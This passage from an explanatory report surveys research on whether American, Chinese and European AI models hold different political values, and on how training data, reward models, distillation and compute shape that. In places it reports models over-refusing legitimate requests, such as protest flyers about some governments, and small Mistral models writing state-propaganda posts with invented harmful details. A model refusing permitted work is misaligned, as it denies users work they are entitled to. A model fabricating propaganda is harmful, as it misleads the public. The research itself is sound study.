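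It also found large differences within countries. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures much more than xAI's Grok did, while Grok was more favourable to advocates of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards supporters of sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model leaned towards central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, some of the differences that look national reflect which customers a company is targeting, and they could change with its business plan.

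### Morality and domestic policy

Chinese models give surprisingly American answers to questions about personal morality. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models released between 2023 and mid-2025. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about things like loyalty, authority and preventing harm. The other was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. They then compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in China and the United States.

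All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to American ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only 0.03 narrower for the Chinese models. Having the models answer in Chinese or instructing them to be Chinese made little difference. On the moral questionnaire, the models resembled Americans mainly because Americans and models from both countries put great weight on preventing harm, while Chinese respondents gave it only average weight. On the survey, the models were closer to Americans in accepting homosexuality and casual sex and in rejecting corporal punishment. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

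Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar agreement about public policy. Before elections, Swiss voters and candidates can fill in a questionnaire called Smartvote, which covers matters such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage. Barmettler gave its 75 questions to models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel between January 2025 and March 2026. He used the answers of 184 members of the Swiss parliament to draw a political map. The 66 models he placed on it formed a tight cluster left of the parliament's centre.

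A model's country did not help predict its place on the map. The test gave a p-value of 0.872, meaning that if country made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 87 percent of the time. This cannot prove that models from different countries are identical, but all the models clustered so tightly that there was little room for countries to differ. Among the 19 leading models, one from each of 19 families, any two agreed 92.3 percent on average, compared with 88.6 percent for two politicians from the same party.

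*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It concluded that models reflect the values of the countries where they were made. The researchers asked two American models and two Chinese ones, Qwen and DeepSeek, all from 2024 and 2025, whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site, such as that governments should ban unpaid internships. The American models tended to show less respect for hierarchy, as Americans do in surveys. But this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups had disagreed, so it could not show how often they agreed. When the researchers used all the relevant statements, Qwen still looked Chinese, but DeepSeek was close to the American models in its attitude to hierarchy and was the most indulgent of the four. With only two models from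 each country, it is easy to mistake a difference between companies for a difference between nations.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies disagree mostly because they asked about different subjects. Pan and Xu asked about Chinese politics, while Haslett and colleagues asked mainly about private morality. Barmettler asked in German about Swiss policy, and Chinese officials have no reason to care what a chatbot says about topics like the Swiss minimum wage.

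Several studies tested the same models on different subjects, and in each the national difference shrank or disappeared when the subject changed. Pan and Xu found that it shrank on less sensitive questions. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of Western models on subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote uncontroversial political posts as readily as most American models. The difference is clearest where a state polices the answers. Elsewhere the models all give broadly liberal answers, probably because developers everywhere use similar training text and methods.

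The studies that found similar values across systems did not test the values that matter most for lock-in. Haslett and colleagues left out the World Values Survey's questions on political regimes because there were no Chinese responses to compare with. The Swiss questionnaire presupposes Swiss democracy. Someone who accepts divorce and wants a minimum wage could support either a democracy or a one-party state, so agreement on those questions is weak evidence that Chinese and American models would agree on free elections or an independent press. The descriptions of political figures come closest to testing this, and they did show a difference.

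Both studies also dropped models that refused too many questions. Haslett and colleagues excluded five of their twenty models from the main World Values Survey comparison, and Barmettler excluded four, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusal is one way models differ, so dropping these models makes the rest look somewhat more alike. But the five that Haslett and colleagues excluded included both American and Chinese models, so their exclusion probably did not hide a large national difference.

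### Foreign policy

If models reflected their countries' interests, this ought to show in their positions on foreign policy. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that had divided the UN General Assembly since 1946. Three were American models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the fourth was DeepSeek's chat model. He told them to judge each text on its content and not to represent any country. He then placed them among the member states using a method political scientists use for real votes, which gives most weight to the resolutions that best separate the countries.

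Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the three American models were closest to Russia on votes since 2001, and DeepSeek was closest to France. All four models were farthest from the United States. Of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported, GPT-5 backed 96 percent and DeepSeek backed 36 percent.

This does not mean that GPT-5 sympathises with Russia, because UN resolutions tend to endorse things that sound good, and GPT-5 supported 97 percent of them. All four models supported a resolution on the right to food that passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A government may oppose such a text because of its clauses on trade or because it distrusts the sponsor, and a model that judges only the wording will miss this. But the exercise does show that a model's nationality did not predict its votes. On a simpler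 measure of agreement, the American models were closest to China, which also votes yes to most resolutions, while DeepSeek agreed less with China than with any other permanent member.

The American models showed a much stronger American leaning when Chupilkin told them who backed a proposal. In a second experiment, *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), he had the same companies' models rate plans for sharing customs data and reports of cyberattacks out of 100, and changed only the name of the power supporting them. GPT-5 gave the plans an average of 80.5 with American support and 66.6 with Chinese support. Gemini dropped from 85.0 to 49.9. DeepSeek rated the two almost equally, at 85.2 and 84.8, when asked only for a score. When he also asked for a short justification, it too favored American-backed plans, giving them 74.8 and Chinese-backed ones 61.5. He ran each combination only ten times, so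 the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest comparison, also found a bias that American and Chinese models share. It tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models in October 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers sent requests for help in gaining power or taking it from somebody else, and swapped the nationalities of the two sides. The odds of a refusal were 17 percent lower when a user from China or one of its allies wanted a party from the United States or one of its allies to lose power than when the nationalities were reversed. The effect was small, with refusal rates never more than 1.7 percentage points apart. The researchers had expected each model to favour its own country, but nothing suggests that American and Chinese models divide this way in such cases.

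These results are in tension with Bladon and Bent's finding that training had made Qwen strongly favour China in disputes between states. The difference may come from Qwen itself, or from asking directly which of two countries was in the right. Either way, a strong national bias in one company's model does not show that national models are generally biased this way.

### Is there a European position?

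The evidence for a difference is weakest for European systems. When Buyl and colleagues compared regions, they grouped European and American models together as Western. However, Teuken, a small German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, was an outlier on the progressive side when it answered in French and Spanish. This suggests that developers who try to build a distinctive European model can partly succeed, but few people use Teuken.

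*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, offers some more support. It measured how positively models wrote about values such as equality and freedom. On one automatic measure, European models had a median score of 0.83 for freedom and Chinese models 0.67. American models ranked second on most values by that measure. A second measure, which used another language model as the judge, gave nearly everything high scores. No model wrote consistently against any of the values, and the benchmark's developers say the regional pattern needs further proof.

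Models from Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, show little sign of a separate political outlook. Mistral Large 2512, from December 2025, was one of the models in Barmettler's test, where country made no difference. Mistral's small Ministral models seem to have few restrictions of any kind, so their willingness to criticize China is weak evidence of a European commitment to free speech. In July 2026 they wrote posts critical of China 94 to 98 percent of the time, but they were almost as willing to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns, and often invented details that made the claims more harmful.

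### From opinions to decisions

A chatbot's stated opinions matter less for lock-in than the decisions it would make if a government relied on it, and the opinions don't reliably predict the decisions. To test this, Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals from Swiss referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no on each. Eight models answered often enough for their results to be used, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 2512.

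The models had agreed most with parties of the left on the questionnaire, but in the referenda most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would take in the referenda. The correlation was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. Barmettler thinks the most likely explanation is that a model may endorse a progressive principle but reject a particular law because of its drawbacks. The models might also have remembered some of the results from their training data, but he found no significant drop in their agreement with the public on votes held after their release.

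The models also differed more from one another here than on the questionnaire. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones. They seemed biased against change more than against either side. Mistral was also inconsistent across languages. It gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages on only half of the proposals, compared with 98 percent for GPT-5.4.

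So models that agree on a questionnaire may still govern differently, and the evidence that models hold the same values is weaker than the number of models behind it suggests. But the differences did not follow national lines. The two models that rejected nearly everything were American and French, while DeepSeek and Qwen voted yes about as often as GPT-5.4 and Claude. Eight models are too few to rule out a national pattern, but in this test, knowing which company made a model was a better guide to its votes than knowing its country.

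## Is the technology itself pushing the systems towards the same values?

Developers in rival countries train on much of the same text, use similar methods, learn from one another's models and often start from the same base model. Any of these practices could make their systems politically alike without anyone intending it. If the effect is strong enough, building more national systems would not widen the range of political values they reflect.

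### Text from the same web

Developers need trillions of words to train a leading model, and the public web is the cheapest place to get them, so developers can end up with similar collections without sharing any files. Ceron and colleagues chose three model families because their training collections barely overlap. Two were American and the third was Falcon, from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. The documents in the three collections still expressed very similar positions on the eight policy issues. In Falcon's collection, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.3 to 1, which lies between the ratios for the two American models. Abu Dhabi is an absolute monarchy, so it is very unlikely that anyone there chose this balance.

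The researchers conclude that a developer's choices about which web pages to keep may do little to change the overall politics of the text. But they studied only English text. Much of the text Chinese developers use is also in English, which may help explain why Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answer moral questions like Americans. Text in other languages can have quite different politics, especially where a government controls the press.

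### When a state supplies the text

Anyone who publishes enough free text can influence the models trained on it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers collected about 530,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts, and another 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government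 or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking official sources.

Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They took distinctive twenty-word phrases from the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words of each and asked it to continue. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data probably included the articles or copies of them.

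Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese, on the scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the smallest. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy. The training also changed its answers in other languages, most of all in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

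The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language and had nine research assistants pick the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75 percent of the time. When the questions had nothing to do with China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance. When another language model judged the answers, it picked the answer to the Chinese question 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for the more capable GPT-4o. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

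The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers favoured its government in the local language compared with English. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and that they cannot know how closely their experiment on Llama resembles commercial training. People who write in Chinese may also think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of censorship. But scripted news changed Llama more than other Chinese text did, so state control is likely part of the explanation. The researchers also replicated the phrase test and the language comparisons on the newest models at publication.

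Models can therefore converge on the views of any state that produces much of the text in a language. This makes asking a foreign model a less reliable way for people to get round their government's censorship, because even an American model may give an answer that partly reflects their own state's press if they ask in their own language. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce online and spoken mainly in one country, because a government's text has the least competition there. But the influence is limited. An answer can be more favourable in Chinese than in English and still be critical, and American models refuse far fewer questions about Chinese politics than most Chinese models do.

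American models also sometimes apply other countries' speech restrictions to users who are not subject to them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. Testers in Australia asked for material criticising various governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about governments that restrict political speech and 14 percent of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested protest flyers about Donald Trump but none of the five about Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

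### Learning from the same preferences

Post-training could make models more alike even if they were pretrained on different text. Reward models learn from many raters' choices, so they favour answers that suit most raters. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of many answers to open-ended requests. Reward models matched these ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer, even among answers of similar overall quality. A developer who trains a model to maximise such scores has little reason to keep answers that only a minority loves.

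An idealised formula shows how far this training can override what a model learned earlier. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the training follows the reward. Suppose one base model favours answer A over answer B by 4 to 1, and another favours B over A by 4 to 1. If the same reward triples the odds of A in both, the first model will favour A by 12 to 1, but the second will still favour B by 4 to 3. If the reward multiplies the odds by 100, the first will give A more than 99 percent of the time and the second 96 percent, a difference few users would notice. The more strongly the models are trained on shared preferences, the less their original leanings affect their answers.

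Reward models also carry biases from their own pretraining. The main experiment in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. Each model scored different words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. Training on the same preferences narrowed the gap, as each model raised its scores for the kind of word it had undervalued, but removing most of the gap took about 100,000 or more human choices. In a further test, that many choices did not close the gap between Alibaba's Qwen and either American model.

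These are broad values rather than party politics, but the result suggests that training on the same preference data will make models more alike, though some differences between the base models will remain.

### Copying across borders

Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. It is cheap and common, but bitterly disputed when it crosses borders. Hetzscholdt (2026) published a survey of the public record, written by Anthropic's model Claude, in *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore's Qwen-based SEA-LION variant*. According to the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and American security agencies have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, and the laboratories deny it. The accusers are commercial and political rivals of the laboratories, and Claude may not be impartial because Anthropic is one of the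 accusers.

Developers can copy rival models without intending to. The same survey reports that DeepSeek told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that its web data might contain text written by models such as GPT-4, while denying that it had deliberately included OpenAI's outputs. As AI-written text spreads across the web, every developer that collects web pages will pick up some of its rivals' answers.

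Developers also use distillation to train American models on the outputs of Chinese ones. DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The evidence is mixed on whether the politics transfers too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues showing that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. But the San Francisco company that distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash found that the censorship did not transfer. One plausible reason is that the new model learns only from the answers its developer collects. A developer who collects answers about programming but not Chinese history could copy the skill without the censorship, while one who copies everything would get both.

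Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the similarity between American and Chinese models comes from distillation. Distillation could explain some of the shared style and framing, but training on overlapping web text would produce much of the same effect without it.

### A national model on a foreign base

Most governments that want their own model adapt somebody else's, since few have the chips and money to train one from scratch. One example is SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore develops with government funding to serve Southeast Asian languages. William Tjhi, the programme's head of AI, says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that the world's language models reflect the worldviews of the American West Coast and China.

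Yet SEA-LION's recent versions all rest on models from one of those two places. The paper *SEA-LION* describes versions built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. One model in the next generation, version 4, uses Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), and another uses Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. So Singapore added a Chinese supplier while still using an American one. A later release uses another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-27B, according to AI Singapore's model description, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.

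Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Singaporean version added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 percent as much. Even a small amount of text can have a large effect on a model's outlook if it comes late in training and concentrates on one subject, as the 6,400 articles did with Llama 2.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Simulated users argued with Qwen and Llama models about 62 political statements. The experiment varied each user's politics separately from the position the user defended, so a left-wing user might oppose a tax because it burdened workers, while a right-wing user might oppose the same tax as state overreach. After adjusting for other differences, the models were 13.6 percentage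 points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. Both the Chinese models (Qwen) and the American models (Llama) leaned this way.

Elbouanani and colleagues then gave two sizes of Qwen3 further training on political articles about the same 52,304 subjects, taken either from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was still 13.1 points more receptive to the left than to the right. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points more receptive to the right. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, which is the base of the Singaporean model, had a leftward gap of 8.6 points after Wikipedia and only 0.1 after Grokipedia.

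The result is encouraging for governments that adapt foreign models, but it concerns a left-right difference that Qwen shares with Llama. It does not show whether Qwen's defence of the Chinese Communist Party would survive adaptation, which would probably worry a Singaporean official more. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds political restrictions even in open-weight models and notes that they can reappear wherever someone runs the model. A developer who adds Thai and Tamil text to improve a model's command of those languages has no particular reason to expect the restrictions to disappear.

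Building a model domestically does not guarantee local values either. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models in the main languages of six countries. Domestic models did not reliably show a better understanding of their own country than foreign ones, and some did much worse.

### How alike are they, and is the similarity growing?

The best-known evidence of similarity comes from requests that have little to do with politics, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Jiang and colleagues sent 100 of these open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers from each model to every request. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. For different pairs of models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71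 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model, which is also Chinese, so coming from the same country made almost no difference. When asked to advertise an iPhone case, DeepSeek and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these scores make the models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Two descriptions of a phone case will get a high similarity score even if their selling points are very different.

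Some real similarity remains, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. But people also compare time to a river, and neither study measured how similar human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt alone made the answers more varied.

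*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring political values. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models ranked the outcomes more similarly. In a separate test on 150 American policy proposals, most models clustered together politically. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is responsible, but they did not test this.

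If the trend continued, models' values would become less varied as the models improved. But at least part of the trend may be an effect of measurement. Less capable models contradicted themselves more often, preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Random errors like these make two models' rankings look different even if their preferences are the same. As models become more consistent, their rankings will look more alike without any change in what they value, and this part of the trend will stop once the errors are gone.

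Newer work also raises doubts about what these rankings predict. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models similar choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their preferred outcomes in return for good work and found that the work did not improve. So even if the models' stated preferences are converging, the models might not make the same decisions in a government ministry.

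### How easily can developers make them differ?

Changing a model's politics takes little computing power. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the political positions of four models using one graphics processor. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training had not covered. If university researchers can do this, so can almost any government with an open-weight model.

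Today's models may be similar mainly because few developers have tried to make them different. China's government has tried on subjects it cares about, and those are where Chinese models stand out. Nothing in the technology prevented it from also demanding a distinctive position on divorce or the minimum wage.

Giving a model a particular set of politics is harder than changing its political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways, and neither model became clearly liberal or conservative. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025)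 found that further training changed models' scores on a popular political quiz, but whether the training text was political made no distinct difference.

The Grokipedia experiment had a more predictable result, perhaps because it used tens of thousands of articles on political subjects. A government that wants its AI to have a coherent outlook probably needs a large body of text that expresses that outlook, and needs to test the system carefully afterwards. States with big media organisations already have the text, but a small democracy with a free press has no collection that uniform and might not want one.

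Because retraining is cheap, if a government publishes a model with distinctive national values, others can remove those values as easily as the government added them. This helps users who want to escape a censor, but it also means that differences between open-weight models will last only as long as somebody maintains them.

### Copied agreement and reasoned agreement

If every leading model came to oppose torture, one explanation might be that their developers had all trained them on the same web pages or copied the same American model. Another might be that the arguments against torture are good enough to persuade anyone who considers them properly.

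If the agreement came from copying, ten models would support the view no more than one would. Other views would have disappeared without anyone answering them, and models trained on a different web would have agreed just as firmly on something else. That would be a loss of pluralism even if the shared view were right, because nobody would be left to notice if it were wrong. Agreement that came from good reasons, the kind Kant hoped for, would also narrow the range of values, but it would be much less worrying as long as people and models would still reconsider when they met a better argument.

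Comparing a model's answers across languages is a rough way to tell whether they rest on good reasons or on its training data, since a good reason is still good in translation. When a model describes the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English, at least one of the answers depends on something other than the merits of the case. The same is true when a model's position changes after its developer replaces one encyclopedia in the training data with another. Much of the present agreement between models therefore seems to come from shared training data. Some of the convergence among the most capable models could have a better cause, because they have more factual knowledge and some political disputes depend on facts.

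If Isaiah Berlin was right that no formula settles conflicts between values such as liberty and equality, even well-informed and careful models should be able to weigh these values differently. If American, Chinese and European models all weighed them the same way, better reasoning would be an unlikely explanation.

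## Will the market leave room for more than one or two systems?

Retraining a model to express different political views is cheap, but those views will have little influence unless the model is good enough for people to choose it. The argument for rival systems therefore depends on several of them surviving in the market. Building a leading model, running one without a foreign government's permission and winning users are separate achievements. A country can spend heavily on a model that hardly anyone uses while its own ministries rely on one that the US government can cut off.

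### Who can build a frontier model?

Only the United States and China have developers at or near the frontier, mainly because of money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The paper proposes ways for "middle powers" such as Japan, South Korea and the European countries to avoid depending on the two leaders. The European Union has invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI computing centres. It offers up to €10 billion of European and national money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The first centres should open around the middle of 2028.

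China's position is harder to measure. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity have differed by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count puts electrical capacity at more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. These figures cover data centres of every kind, and they measure electricity, which China has in much better supply than good chips.

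One of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the campus's capacity at about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

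American export controls explain much of the gap, because they limit Huawei's access to the technology for making advanced chips. Huawei produces fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two differences to estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Smuggling would not close the gap. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

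Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. This rented capacity helps explain how Chinese developers keep up, but it also makes part of China's AI industry dependent on foreign providers, which Washington could pressure.

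Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite all this. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the front of the race between models and call GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 the latest in a run of striking releases. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that this can last. His essay for Asterisk magazine, *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, argues that training and running advanced models is becoming so expensive that companies just behind the leaders will fall further behind. Similar predictions made since the export controls began in 2022 have so far been wrong about the quality of Chinese models. But computing power also determines how many people a developer can serve, and the shortage is more likely to hold China back there.

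No other country is close to the United States or China. Brookings, citing South Korean government figures, reports that American developers produced 59 of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable ones in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight. That is impressive for South Korea, but notable models are not necessarily among the best, and Brookings says Korean models do not match the leading American and Chinese ones. Britain's most powerful computer, Isambard-AI, has 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Each chip is roughly as powerful as an H100, so Isambard-AI is about as far behind Horinger as Horinger is behind Colossus 2.

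### Who can run one without permission?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. They came back after 18 days, according to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (Wang Zhiyuan 王智远, 2026), an article about the quiet spread of Chinese models abroad. In return, Anthropic promised to cooperate with government reviews of new models, and the department kept the power to repeat the order. Foreign customers lost the best American AI only briefly and could use Anthropic's other models throughout, but they learned that a single order could interrupt a service their banks and hospitals might rely on.

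Users of an open-weight model are safe from such an order, but they still need chips, and most good ones come from Nvidia and are subject to American export law. A country that could no longer buy new chips would keep the ones it had, so its AI services would probably grow slow and outdated over several years, which is a less serious threat than losing them overnight.

Many governments try to reduce the risk by paying a foreign company to run its systems inside the country. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, warns that technology companies now sell "sovereignty as a service", with local data centres and legal safeguards that can make a customer more dependent while appearing to give it control. China's exports can have the same effect. CSET reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, sells foreign governments its models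 with the hardware to run them on their own premises. CSET's examples of countries that can host AI locally in this way while still relying on Chinese technology include Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya.

Apart from the United States, China is much closer than any other country to running good models on its own chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training is harder than answering users' questions, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech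 Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, the United States can still slow China's developers but can no longer stop them.

### Four sovereign projects

Outside the two leading countries, a national model usually relies on foreign suppliers for some parts and keeps others under local control. These four projects are among the more ambitious.

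| Project | Origin of the model | Chips | Funding | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Developed by the company | Nvidia | Private, including Microsoft | General models, behind the American and Chinese leaders |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Trained from scratch by public institutions | Nvidia | Public | General model with 70 billion parameters, well behind the frontier |
| Noetra (Japan) | In development in Japan | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned | 44 companies and organisations, with state backing | Models for robots and industry, the first due around fiscal year 2028 |
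| Lumen Sovereign (UK) | From scratch, according to its developer | Nvidia, in Isambard-AI | Start-up with computing time from the state | Coding model, with a commercial launch planned for early 2027 |

All four rely on Nvidia, but Apertus is otherwise the most independent. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025, along with its training data and code, so anyone can check what went into it. About 40 percent of its training text was in languages other than English. Its developers reported results close to the best among fully open models, though none of the world's leading systems is fully open. Apertus shows that a small country can make its own general model, but not that the model will be widely used.

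Mistral needs revenue, and this is changing its business. It still develops models, but Brookings describes it as expanding into renting out European computing capacity and hosting other developers' models, and as relying more on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Customers get some legal protection when a European company hosts a foreign model, but this does not make the model's answers more European.

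Lumen Sovereign is still a plan, and its developer, Cosine, is barely three years old. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large British companies have agreed to help design it, but the memoranda of understanding they signed do not commit them to buying anything. It is also somewhat unclear what building it "from scratch" means. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* contrasts Lumen with models adapted from existing open-source ones. But Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* describes a stage of enlarging a model and continuing its pretraining until it has a trillion parameters, and does not name the starting model. The two accounts are consistent if Cosine also trained that smaller model.

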